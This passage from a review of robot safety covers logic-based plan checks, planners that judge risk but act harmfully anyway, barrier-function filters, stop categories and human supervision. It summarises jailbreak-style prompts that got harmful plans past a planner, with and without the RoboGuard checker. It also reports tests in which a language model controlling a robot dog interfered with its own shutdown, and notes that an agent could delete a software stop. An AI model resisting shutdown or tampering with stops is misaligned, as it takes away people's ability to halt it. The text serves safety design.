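φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. The proof takes the formulas as given, so it doesn't cover the earlier step in which a language model decides what "don't harm anyone" means in a particular building. RoboGuard's failures occurred in that step. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

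The tests used 70 harmful requests in three kinds of simulated environment. The planner almost always refused direct requests, with or without RoboGuard. When the researchers used prompts designed to get past its refusals, it accepted 92.3% of the harmful requests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the prompts were tailored using full knowledge of RoboGuard's internal state. On a physical robot, such prompts worked every time without RoboGuard and never with it. All ten safe tasks succeeded with or without RoboGuard.

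In one set of tests, removing written reasoning raised the share of harmful requests that got through from 4.3% to 12.8%.

These are very good results against people who want the robot to do harm. They are weaker evidence about honest mistakes, such as putting a mug down on a hand, which are probably more common in a home. The formulas also depend on the map. In one physical test, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no formula about people and let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a formula that kept the robot from driving into them. If the camera never detects the hand on the shelf, the proof will still hold, because no formula will cover the hand.

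Formulas like these also treat each step as a single unit. "Place the mug on the top shelf" would be one true-or-false symbol that leaves out how fast the arm moves and what it brushes against. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that temporal logic may be the wrong tool where a robot's dynamics matter.

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) makes two other criticisms of logic-based checks in general: they stop the task instead of finding a safe way to finish it, and they struggle when a harmless instruction becomes dangerous as the scene changes. The second applies only partly to RoboGuard, which writes new formulas when the map changes. The first seems fair, since a person who saw a hand on the shelf would ask its owner to move it, or would put the mug at the other end.

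### Whether the planner can check itself

Several results suggest that a planner shouldn't be the only checker of its own plans, even though it has the request and the images and is usually more capable than any small model that could check its work.

Chang and colleagues tested twelve models on the same scenes in two ways. In one test, the model controlled the robot. In the other, it only judged whether carrying out the instruction would be a safety risk. Ten of the twelve called more than 87% of the dangerous instructions risky, but only two refused more than 70% of them when they were in control. GPT-6 Luna, for example, called 95.6% of them risky but refused only 12.8% and did harm in 63.4%. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged that closing the microwave near the cat was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat but hit the cat while closing the door.

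The first set of figures is probably a little too high. The risk question covered only dangerous instructions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and there is no false-alarm rate for comparison. But the gap is too wide for this to explain it in every model.

The models' written comments suggest that they overlooked the danger more often than they misread the scene. In 48.7% of the harmful episodes, the comments left out the victim or didn't identify the source of the danger as a danger. The model had misread the scene in only 8.7%. A model that overlooked the cat while doing the task may well detect it when asked about it, whereas asking the same model again would achieve little if misreading were the main problem. The comments were written after each decision, so they are imperfect evidence of what the model had taken into account. Having the model write some reasoning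 before it acted made almost no difference.

Older models had a similar problem. In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave five of them openly harmful instructions in a simulated home. The models identified the objects involved at least 95% of the time. They rejected 32–90% of the instructions to harm people, but only 2–33% of those to damage the robot or its surroundings. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which has 1,312 tasks for web, phone and robot agents, reports that fewer than 40% of the agents it tested could complete tasks and stay safe throughout. Because it mixes robots with software agents, it is weaker evidence about robots than the tests by Chang and colleagues.

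*When the World Is the Test Suite* also suggests that checking is easier than planning and checking at once. Agents that reliably approved valid actions when they had all the evidence did far less well when they had to gather the evidence and act on it themselves.

The same model can therefore be a useful checker if it is queried separately. In RoboGuard, GPT-4o both planned the tasks and wrote the safety rules, but the rule-writing model never received the user's request, so the request could not influence the rules.

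A separate question doesn't remove shared blind spots, though. If a planner and a checker each miss 10% of dangers, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when their errors are the same. Two copies of one model using the same camera will both miss a hand hidden behind the mug, and both may treat a medicine bottle as an ordinary object. A different model would help with the bottle, but only another camera would help with the hand.

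Google DeepMind relies on the planner as at least one layer of checking. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ER 2 along with ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for planners that use a VLA as a tool. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. These are the right things to measure for a check at the handoff, because withholding a call stops the robot before it moves. The announcement gives no scores, but Utomo notes that the company put them in a separate safety report.

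Parada also says that ER 2 can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Industrial robots have a protective stop that sounds similar, but engineers call such a function *safety-rated* only after they have assessed how likely it is to fail. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, says the company's models are designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". ER 2 detects people much more reliably than its predecessor on a benchmark, but that result isn't a safety rating, and Google DeepMind still tells users to keep the model out of safety-critical work.

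Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends connecting the VLA to both a reasoning model that can recognize danger and hardware-specific low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. The reasoning model can flag a medicine bottle beside a baby, which a force limit would not detect. The controllers can react if a child runs in front of the robot after the planner has sent its message.

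## Checking motion and stopping the robot

If a child runs in front of the robot after the planner has sent its last message, protecting the child requires a check on the robot's motion, because a check on the planner's messages happens too early. The robot keeps moving until the motion check reacts.

### Stopping distance

A robot moving at speed v covers v × t metres during a reaction time of t seconds. It then needs v²/(2a) metres to brake, where a is its deceleration:

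stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A robot moving at 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, travels 0.1 metres while braking at 5 m/s². Its total stopping distance is 0.2 metres if it reacts in 0.1 seconds and 3.1 metres if it reacts in three seconds. Better brakes would hardly shorten the longer distance, because the robot covers 3 metres of it before braking starts.

A person walking towards the robot also keeps moving during both the reaction and the 0.2 seconds of braking. Engineers who work out safe distances for industrial robots commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

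| Reaction time | Distance the robot travels | Gap needed if a person walks towards it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 s (one cycle of a legged robot's controller) | 0.11 m | 0.45 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.20 m | 0.68 m |
| 1 s (the interval between planner runs in Hi Robot) | 1.1 m | 3.0 m |
| 3 s | 3.1 m | 8.2 m |

Most kitchens are less than eight metres long. If a robot relied on a planner that takes three seconds to respond, it would have to stay below 7 centimetres a second to stop within 0.2 metres. A faster robot needs a *runtime filter*, which inspects each motor command before the robot executes it and changes or blocks unsafe ones.

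### Control barrier functions

The low-level controllers that Google DeepMind recommends beneath its VLA have to keep the arm from colliding with things. One well-studied way to do this is a *control barrier function*. An engineer chooses a function h(x) of the state x, which includes the positions of the robot and of nearby obstacles. States where h(x) is at least zero count as safe. The filter then requires every command to satisfy

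dh/dt ≥ −α h(x),

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. As long as the condition holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never drops below zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

Many commands usually satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one nearest to what the policy asked for:

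minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h(x).

Here u is the command sent to the motors. For most robots, dh/dt depends linearly on u, so the problem is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve in milliseconds.

Take a gripper that moves along a line towards a hand x metres away and must stay at least ten centimetres from it. Then h = x − 0.1. If the gripper approaches at speed u and the hand is still, h falls at the rate u, so the condition becomes

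u ≤ α (x − 0.1).

Suppose α is 2 per second and the policy keeps asking for 0.4 m/s:

| Distance to the hand | Fastest permitted approach | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.12 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 |

The filter starts to slow the gripper smoothly when it is 30 centimetres from the hand. If the hand moves towards the gripper at 0.5 m/s when they are 20 centimetres apart, the limit on the gripper's speed towards the hand becomes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 m/s, so the gripper has to back away at 0.3 m/s or faster. If a wall behind it prevents that, no command satisfies the condition, and the robot needs another fallback.

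The example also shows why the filter can't run as slowly as the planner. At 60 centimetres, the filter permits 1 m/s. If the next check came three seconds later, a policy that kept moving the robot at that speed would hit the hand after 0.6 seconds. With 83 checks a second, the remaining margin shrinks by at most 2.4% between checks.

A real arm can't change speed instantly, so engineers include the braking distance in the function, for instance h = x − 0.1 − v²/(2a). The guarantee also requires that the sensors have located the hand, that the model of the robot's movement is accurate, and that a permitted command exists.

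### A simple controller in reserve

A second approach leaves the policy's commands alone until they become dangerous, then takes control away. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001 as the *Simplex architecture*. It pairs a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one could still recover from the robot's current state. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

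For a wheeled robot, the simple controller might just brake. At 1 m/s, the robot can recover if the nearest obstacle is more than 11.2 centimetres away, which is the 10 centimetres it needs for braking plus the 1.2 centimetres it covers before the next check. The policy can command any motion while the robot is in this recoverable region. The switch to braking must come before the robot leaves the region, because even a perfectly verified brake can't stop it from that speed in five centimetres.

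This works even if nobody understands the fast policy, because the monitor needs only the robot's position, its speed and the location of obstacles. The policy could even be a VLA that doesn't respond to its messages. Finding a simple controller is the hard part. A stationary arm can usually hold still, but no equally simple controller keeps a walking humanoid from falling.

Waymo's driverless taxis use a related arrangement. In December 2025 the company described a driving model with a fast part that combines camera, lidar and radar data and a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, such as a burning car. The model generates a trajectory for the next few seconds, and a separate layer on board the car validates it. The validator can compare the trajectory with where other road users are likely to be, which a check on a single motor command can't do. A validator could check a robot's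 action chunks in the same way, since a chunk also shows where the arm is about to go. Waymo's description doesn't include how often the layer rejects a trajectory, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributes to the cars' safety.

### Distances without meanings

Both kinds of filter use the positions of objects but don't identify them, so they would keep the gripper ten centimetres from a cushion just as they would from a hand. They also wouldn't prevent harm that involves no collision, as with the medicine bottle and the baby. A robot has to touch some of the objects around it, so a person or another system must specify which ones the filter should allow.

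*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) gets this information from the VLA. Its filter identifies the object the arm is reaching for from the network's attention, which shows which parts of the image most influence the output, and keeps the arm away from everything else. With stationary obstacles, the policy had far fewer collisions with the filter than without it. But the filter relies on the policy's choice of target, so if π0.5 reaches for the tomato sauce when the planner specified barbecue sauce, the filter will presumably let the arm touch the tomato sauce.

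A filter's rule can also fail to match the danger. When a robot takes apart used batteries, a conductive object can cause a short circuit by bridging both terminals, but touching only one doesn't complete the circuit. A filter that keeps metal away from each terminal separately would block a lot of harmless work. Writing a rule about both terminals together requires knowing how batteries work. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) tests whether such a rule gives a better balance of safety and useful work by comparing rules with the same margin and fallback.

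A vision-language model can supply some of the missing knowledge. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), one model names the hazard in the scene, a detector locates it, and a barrier program adjusts the arm's motion around it. Each step can fail. If the first model doesn't name a person's hand, for example, the detector won't search for it and the barrier program won't keep the arm away from it. The filter also has to cover the whole robot. In another filter used for comparison, the spheres representing the robot's body don't reach the open fingertips, the part most likely to touch someone.

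Telling the policy to be careful doesn't seem to work. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) added various safety prompts to a VLA's task description, and none improved its results. The language part of the network still contained some knowledge about which obstacles are dangerous, but this knowledge didn't reliably affect the robot's movement. This resembles the earlier finding that VLAs can encode an instruction without following it.

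#### Fitting meaning into the time available

*Your Model Already Knows* gives a breakdown of where the time goes in one control step:

| Part of the filter | Time |
|---|---|
| Finding objects in the image | 19.3 ms |
| Working out their positions from depth data | 9.1 ms |
| Identifying the target | 9.4 ms |
| Solving the quadratic program | 11.4 ms |

The filter takes 49 milliseconds in total, out of a budget of 50. The barrier calculation takes less than a quarter of that time, and perception takes most of the rest. Such a filter is fast enough for an arm that takes 20 commands a second but not for a legged robot that needs 83.

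Safety filters that accept rules in plain language need more computing time. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that takes a constraint written in English and learns to estimate whether the robot can still avoid breaking it. The filter can either switch directly to a safe action, much as Simplex does, or search for a safe action close to the one the policy proposed. One configuration took more than 200 milliseconds, over four times its 50-millisecond limit. The simulator was paused during this delay in the tests, but a physical robot moving at 1 m/s would travel more than 20 centimetres in that time.

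### Letting a verdict age

Another way to deal with a slow model is to keep it out of the control loop. Every second or so, a vision-language model classifies whether an obstacle is a person. A fast filter runs constantly and sets its margin according to the latest result. Between results, the filter could always use the margin for a person, but then the robot might never get past a box on the table. If the filter uses the last result instead, a hand can arrive just after the model has reported a box.

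A safety layer published in August 2026 makes the margin depend on the verdict's age. It keeps a number p between 0 and 1 for how strongly it should treat the object as a person. A fresh verdict moves p up or down, and p then drifts back towards a cautious value p₀:

p(age) = p₀ + (p_fresh − p₀) × e^(−λ × age)

The constant λ sets how fast old evidence loses its influence. With invented numbers, suppose the margin is 5 centimetres plus 30 × p, the cautious value is 0.7, a fresh "box" verdict gives p = 0.1, and half of the difference disappears every second. The margin starts at 8 centimetres and grows to 17 after one second and 21.5 after two. If no new verdict arrives, it approaches 26, so the robot keeps a wider margin when the model crashes. The drawback is that after a "person" verdict, p starts above the cautious value and the margin slowly shrinks.

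The developers tried the layer on a small tabletop arm. When the filter always assumed a person, the arm never moved while a box was in the way. When it relied on the latest verdict, the arm finished all six runs, but in one of them the tool entered the area where the camera had located the box, after the detector had briefly lost track of it. With the age-aware margin, the arm kept clear in all three runs and finished two. These are far too few runs to show that the layer is safer, and the lost track was a detection fault, not the result of an old verdict. In a larger comparison in a simplified simulation, the age-aware rule did better than relying on the latest verdict when neither had an extra buffer, but it had no advantage when both had the same extra buffer.

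The developers also found two gaps in their design. The software measured a verdict's age from when the model answered, not from when the camera took the image, so the margin was slightly too small. The filter also applied only to the tip of the tool, and in simulation the forearm sometimes passed through the space that the tip had to avoid.

### Steering the motion as the policy generates it

A filter changes a command after the policy has produced it. Many VLAs build up an action chunk gradually from random numbers, which gives engineers a chance to influence the chunk while it takes shape. *Zero-Shot VLA Adaptation with Retrieved Guidance* (2026) gives the general form:

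v_guided = v − γ ∇L

Here v is the direction in which the policy would adjust the unfinished chunk at each step, L is a cost that is high when the chunk breaks some constraint, and ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest. The constant γ sets how strongly L affects the adjustment. The policy needs no retraining. If L is high near a hand, the finished chunk may curve round the hand, whereas a barrier filter that acts on one command at a time might only stop the gripper in front of it. In earlier work the constraint came from a person or a planner, so it could be part of the handoff message, like the cost maps in VoxPoser.

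In *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026), a policy without guidance collided in every trial of two obstacle tests. Steering it with guidance at one strength reduced the collision rate to 74% in the first test and 82% in the second. Guidance also helped π0.5 considerably on a standard benchmark, but the robot still broke the constraints noticeably often at every strength tested. Projecting the finished actions onto the permitted ones avoided obstacles about as well as the other methods, but it took much longer and the time varied more. Unpredictable delay is a drawback in a safety function because engineers have to plan for the longest delay.

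If γ is small, the policy's learned behaviour outweighs the guidance, and if it is large, the chunk may stop resembling anything the policy learned to do. *DetAug* (2026) cites an earlier criticism that guidance works only when the training data already contains a good variety of movements. If every recording reaches for the mug from the right, there may be no sensible left-hand route to steer towards. For the same reason, generating several chunks and picking the safest can't help much when all of them pass through the obstacle.

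Corrections made one moment at a time can also conflict. The EmbodiSteer method adjusts each predicted position of the arm separately. *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) argues that the adjusted positions may not form a coherent movement that both avoids the obstacle and makes progress. One correction might send the arm to the left of a vase and the next to the right. Real-time chunking has to smooth over a similar conflict between two chunks.

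Researchers can also use guidance to find out why a policy fails. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) studies Alpamayo 1.5, the driving model whose behaviour improved when Karnik and colleagues corrected its reasoning. The test set has 273 moments from recorded drives in which the car is travelling at 4 m/s or more with a stationary object 8 to 45 metres ahead in its path. As the title suggests, the model perceives the obstacle but doesn't brake for it. Adding a safety constraint during generation tests whether the model can produce a braking trajectory. If it can, a separate check that reacts directly to the obstacle would have helped, but better perception would not.

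### Detecting failure from inside the policy

Distance checks miss failures that involve no forbidden position, such as a gripper closing on nothing and moving to the shelf empty. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for such cases that uses a VLA's internal activity. It is trained on recordings of successful and failed attempts, and it outputs the likelihood that the current attempt will fail. The idea is that a network's activity during failing attempts has something in common across tasks, so the detector can work on tasks that weren't in its training data. In tests with OpenVLA and two versions of π0, in simulation and on real robots, the detector gave a better trade-off between accuracy and early warning than the alternatives.

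The system raises an alarm when that score passes a threshold, which SAFE sets from past results using *conformal prediction*. In the simplest form of this method, an engineer runs the robot until it has succeeded 99 times, records the highest score from each successful attempt, and sets the threshold at the 90th lowest of these. A new successful attempt will then set off a false alarm at most 10% of the time, provided it resembles the earlier ones. The method doesn't guarantee what share of failures it will catch.

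A 10% false-alarm rate is tolerable for some uses. Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks a day and succeeds at 90, and its detector catches eight of the ten failures. The detector would raise 17 alarms a day, nine of them false. If an alarm only returns control to the planner, which checks the scene again and continues, each false alarm wastes a few seconds. If every alarm summons a person, that person will soon start responding more slowly, including to real failures.

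A failure detector is also a poor substitute for a safety filter because its training labels, like SayCan's reward, record only whether the robot completed the task.

### What happens when the robot stops

Stopping sounds like the one command that can't go wrong, but there are several ways to do it. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

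| Category | What the machine does | An arm on a bench | A balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Brakes lock the joints | Falls |
| 1 | Stops under control, then cuts power | Slows down, then the brakes lock | Can sit or kneel first |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps the power on | Holds its position | Stands and keeps balancing |

A humanoid needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. If it toppled like a rigid rod of length L, its head would hit the floor at √(3gL), which is about 7 m/s (25 km/h) for a height of 1.7 metres. With limp joints it would crumple and probably land somewhat more slowly, but it would still be dangerous to anyone next to it. Cutting the power is therefore an especially bad way to protect a child who has just run in front of the robot.

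Even a controlled stop takes space. In a standard simplified model of walking, a robot moving at 1 m/s with its centre of mass one metre above the ground has to put a foot about 32 centimetres ahead of that centre to come to rest. If a child is standing there, the robot needs a different way to avoid a collision.

Category 1 and 2 stops also need the balance controller to keep working during the emergency. In Figure's Helix 02, that controller is a neural network, so engineers would have to trust software that is hard to verify. If the VLA moves only the arms and a separate controller handles the legs, engineers can switch off the VLA and leave the robot standing. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) extended its model from the upper body to whole humanoids. When one model moves the entire body, it is less clear what engineers can safely switch off.

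#### What the standards require

ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including fences, sensors and tools. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and must override everything else the robot is doing. The 2025 edition also includes earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. The two main ways to protect those people are to keep the robot at a distance, calculated much like the one in the first table, or to limit the force of any contact. The standard also requires a way to move the arm without motor power, so that someone's trapped hand can be freed when the brakes are locked.

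The standard requires protective functions to meet a stated level of reliability. A common requirement, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years of continuous operation. ER 2 makes an error about one time in 14 when detecting nearby people. That rate covers misjudged images rather than equipment failures, so the two figures measure different things, but the gap helps explain why Google DeepMind doesn't offer its models' ability to stop for people as a safety-rated function.

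ISO 10218 was developed around arms bolted to the floor, for which cutting the power is usually safe. A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. It is still a draft, so its requirements may change and manufacturers can't yet certify a humanoid against it. Both standards are for industrial robots, so they don't cover a humanoid that folds laundry in a home.

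### A stop that the planner can't refuse

The stop that Hansen and Xu describe for ER 2 works through the planner, which has to detect the person, decide to stop and issue the right command. If the planner is slow, has crashed or is waiting for a network connection, the robot doesn't stop. The planner may also misjudge the situation, as GPT-6 Astra did with the cat and the microwave door.

The planner might even work against the stop, because a language model working on a task can treat an interruption as an obstacle to finishing it. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has reported tests in which a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes interfered with its own shutdown. Designers can guard against this without knowing why a model would do it.

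OpenRUA gives its coding agent terminal access to the robot. An agent with that access could change or delete a stop that exists only as a program on the same computer, perhaps while fixing something else. It is safer to connect the stop button and the person-detecting scanner to a separate safety controller that the planner can't write to. That controller commands the stop directly, and only a person can reset it. On a humanoid, the balance controller also has to be protected from the planner, because it lowers the robot to the ground during a stop.

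## What a human supervisor can see and do in time

A stop button protects people only if someone presses it in time. A supervisor can also step in much earlier, for instance by refusing a plan before the robot moves. Stepping in earlier gives the supervisor more time, but they can see less of what the robot will do.

| What the person does | What they see | Time for a sound decision | Handoff messages that make it possible |
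|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal and the rules | The request and a list of the robot's abilities | Minutes or longer | Skill calls from a fixed list |
| Approves a plan | The steps and a picture of the scene | 10–30 seconds for a short plan, many minutes for a long program | Skill calls, sentences, marks on an image, short programs |
| Answers the robot's question | A few options and the current view | 10–60 seconds | Options in words or marks |
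| Corrects the robot in words | The robot moving | 2–3 seconds, plus the planner's response time | Sentences that the policy follows |
| Takes over by remote control | Live video | A few seconds to take the controls, perhaps half a minute to use them well | None |
| Presses stop | The robot, or an alarm | 1–2 seconds | None |

The times are rough estimates, and the last three rows assume that the person is already watching.

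Approving a plan works well when the robot can wait. At four words a second, a person needs ten seconds to read a 40-word plan and may need another ten to compare it with the picture. Approving every message is much harder. If the planner sends one every eight seconds and the person spends five seconds on each, a single robot takes up 63% of their time. Hi Robot's planner can send a new command every second, which is too fast for anyone to approve, and a person can't read a command sent as a latent vector.

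Spoken corrections, which Hi Robot and RT-H accept, work only if the policy responds when the words change. If it does not respond, as when π0.5 kept reaching for the original sauce, the person may have to press stop instead. Even a watchful person takes about 1.5 seconds to react, so a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 1.6 metres before stopping.

### Takeover delay and routine approval

The best evidence on takeover comes from cars that drive themselves part of the time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. Driving well again takes longer, and in *Transition to Manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

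Those drivers were already sitting in the car, whereas someone who has just connected to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen also has to work out where it is, what it is holding and who is nearby. Remote control is therefore reasonable for rescuing a robot that has stopped safely, but poor for preventing an accident that is seconds away.

Approval has a different weakness in that people get used to saying yes. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Dangerous plans may be rarer than that, and a supervisor who has approved several hundred harmless plans has little reason to expect the next to be different.

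Some evidence on how people supervise agents comes from everyday use of software. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding tool let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is sensible for software, where people can undo many mistakes, but less so for robots, which can cause irreversible harm such as a broken glass or a burn.

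A company can measure how attentive its supervisors are by occasionally showing them dangerous plans that the software never sends to a robot and counting how many they reject. Airports test X-ray screeners in much the same way.

### How a robot can decide when to ask

Supervisors would have less to do if the robot asked for help only when it needed to. But a planner's own confidence is a poor guide to when that is, because language models are often confident when they are wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo that corrects for this:

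1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model has to pick one of the five by letter. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. Software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, the method that SAFE uses to set its alarm. Engineers collect N practice situations and label the right option in each. For every situation they calculate

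κ = 1 − score of the right option,

which is high when the model gave the right option a low score. If they will accept a failure rate of ε, they sort the κ values from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The threshold is 1 minus that value.

Suppose the right options in nine practice situations scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.12 (invented numbers). For a failure rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest κ is 0.70, so the threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. For a failure rate of 10%, the position is 9 and the threshold drops to 0.12.

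| Request | Highest scores | Allowing 20% failures | Allowing 10% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the mug on the shelf", with two mugs in view | Blue mug 0.48, white mug 0.37 | Asks which mug | Asks which mug |
| "Put my mug on the shelf", from someone who usually uses the blue one | Blue mug 0.80, white mug 0.14 | Moves the blue mug | Asks which mug |

If the new situation is drawn in the same way as the nine practice ones, its κ is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the first eight, in which case the right option scores at least 0.30 and stays in the set. This holds even if the model's scores are badly inflated, because the threshold depends on how the model scored the right options in the practice situations.

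For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues use the lowest score that the right option received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. Labeling the 400 practice situations in their experiments took about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer tasks.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires new situations to resemble the practice ones, and they may not once the robot moves to another home. It also assumes that the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. If the text doesn't mention a hand on the top shelf, the model may give "put the mug on the top shelf" a score of 0.95, and the robot won't ask the person.

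The promised success rate is also an average over all situations, so a robot that is right 85% of the time could still be wrong in nearly every dangerous situation if those are rare.

With a real arm sorting toy food, KnowNo's target was to choose the right plan in 75% of trials. It did so in 76% and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% without any help. With a mobile robot in an office kitchen and a target of 85%, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The difference comes from failures in carrying out the plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

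Reaching these targets took a lot of human help. The food-sorting robot asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, though the team had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so an ordinary kitchen should produce fewer questions. KnowNo makes up for a weaker planner by asking for more help. When the team replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was worse at choosing among lettered options, plans still met the 85% target, but the share of tasks with a question rose from 67% to 86%.

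*CoFineLLM* (2025) aims to reduce the number of questions by building conformal prediction into the planner's training instead of adding it afterwards. The model learns to produce smaller sets of options, and the paper reports far fewer requests for help than with earlier methods. *INSIGHT* (2025) studies help requests from the VLA itself. These matter because the policy can struggle with a slippery mug even when the plan is clear, and KnowNo cannot detect this.

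### How many robots one person can answer

Suppose each robot asks one question every 20 minutes and a person takes one minute to answer. Twenty robots then produce 60 questions an hour, which fully occupies one person. Queues form well before that, because questions arrive at irregular times. If N is the number of robots, the person is busy for a fraction ρ = N/20 of the time. In the simplest queueing model, where questions arrive at random and answers vary in length around one minute, the average wait before the person turns to a question is

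wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes.

| Robots | Time the person is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 15 | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 19 minutes |

The formula assumes that robots keep sending questions at the same rate while they wait. If they stop work while waiting, they send them less often, which limits the queue. With twenty robots, the average wait would then be just under three minutes, and the person would be busy 84% of the time. Three minutes is still long enough for the picture attached to a question to be badly out of date.

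The food-sorting robot would need far more attention. If each step took 30 seconds and the robot asked a question at 58% of them, it would ask one question for every 52 seconds of work. If each answer took a minute, one person could not keep up with two such robots.

Robots can also send many questions at once. When a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent so many requests for confirmation at dark junctions that answers were delayed, and some of the cars added to the congestion. A fleet of home robots could have the same problem if a faulty software update made them all send the same question at once and there were only enough supervisors for the average rate of questions.

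### Remote advice for driverless cars

Driverless vehicles are the largest test so far of people supervising many robots from a distance. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that staff at the trucking company Aurora can advise a truck but can't drive it. If nobody answers a request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's staff can suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's usual range, and the vehicle can reject, adjust or delay their suggestions.

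Waymo's cars similarly send a request when a situation is ambiguous. According to the company's letter to the senator, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question before anyone replies. Household robots could also ask early, while they still have something useful to do, so that they spend less time waiting for an answer.

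The car can also reject the advice. In one case that Waymo describes, it delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Unlike a VLA that ignores its instruction, the car rejects a suggestion after checking it against newer sensor data.

Network delay is one reason to limit staff to advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers nearly seven metres in the half-second a signal takes to reach a worker abroad and return, not counting the worker's reaction time. Waymo's only tool for moving a car remotely lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, and the company had never used it outside training.

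Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were on the road, each could get at most 1.4 minutes of a person's time an hour, while each robot in the staffing example needs three. Waymo can manage with so few people partly because the car handles every emergency itself, so a late answer delays the car but shouldn't cause a crash.

None of these three companies told Senator Markey how often its vehicles request help, so outsiders can't calculate how busy the staff are. Markey's office (2026) concluded that safety practices varied widely across the industry and that companies disclosed very little about them.

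### Remote control of home humanoids

NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X, relies on people much more directly. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, announced that owners could schedule a company employee to guide the robot through chores it doesn't know. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports that NEO did no tasks on its own in a Wall Street Journal test. An employee wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body. A year after the launch, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still describes NEO as dependent on remote operators for complicated chores.

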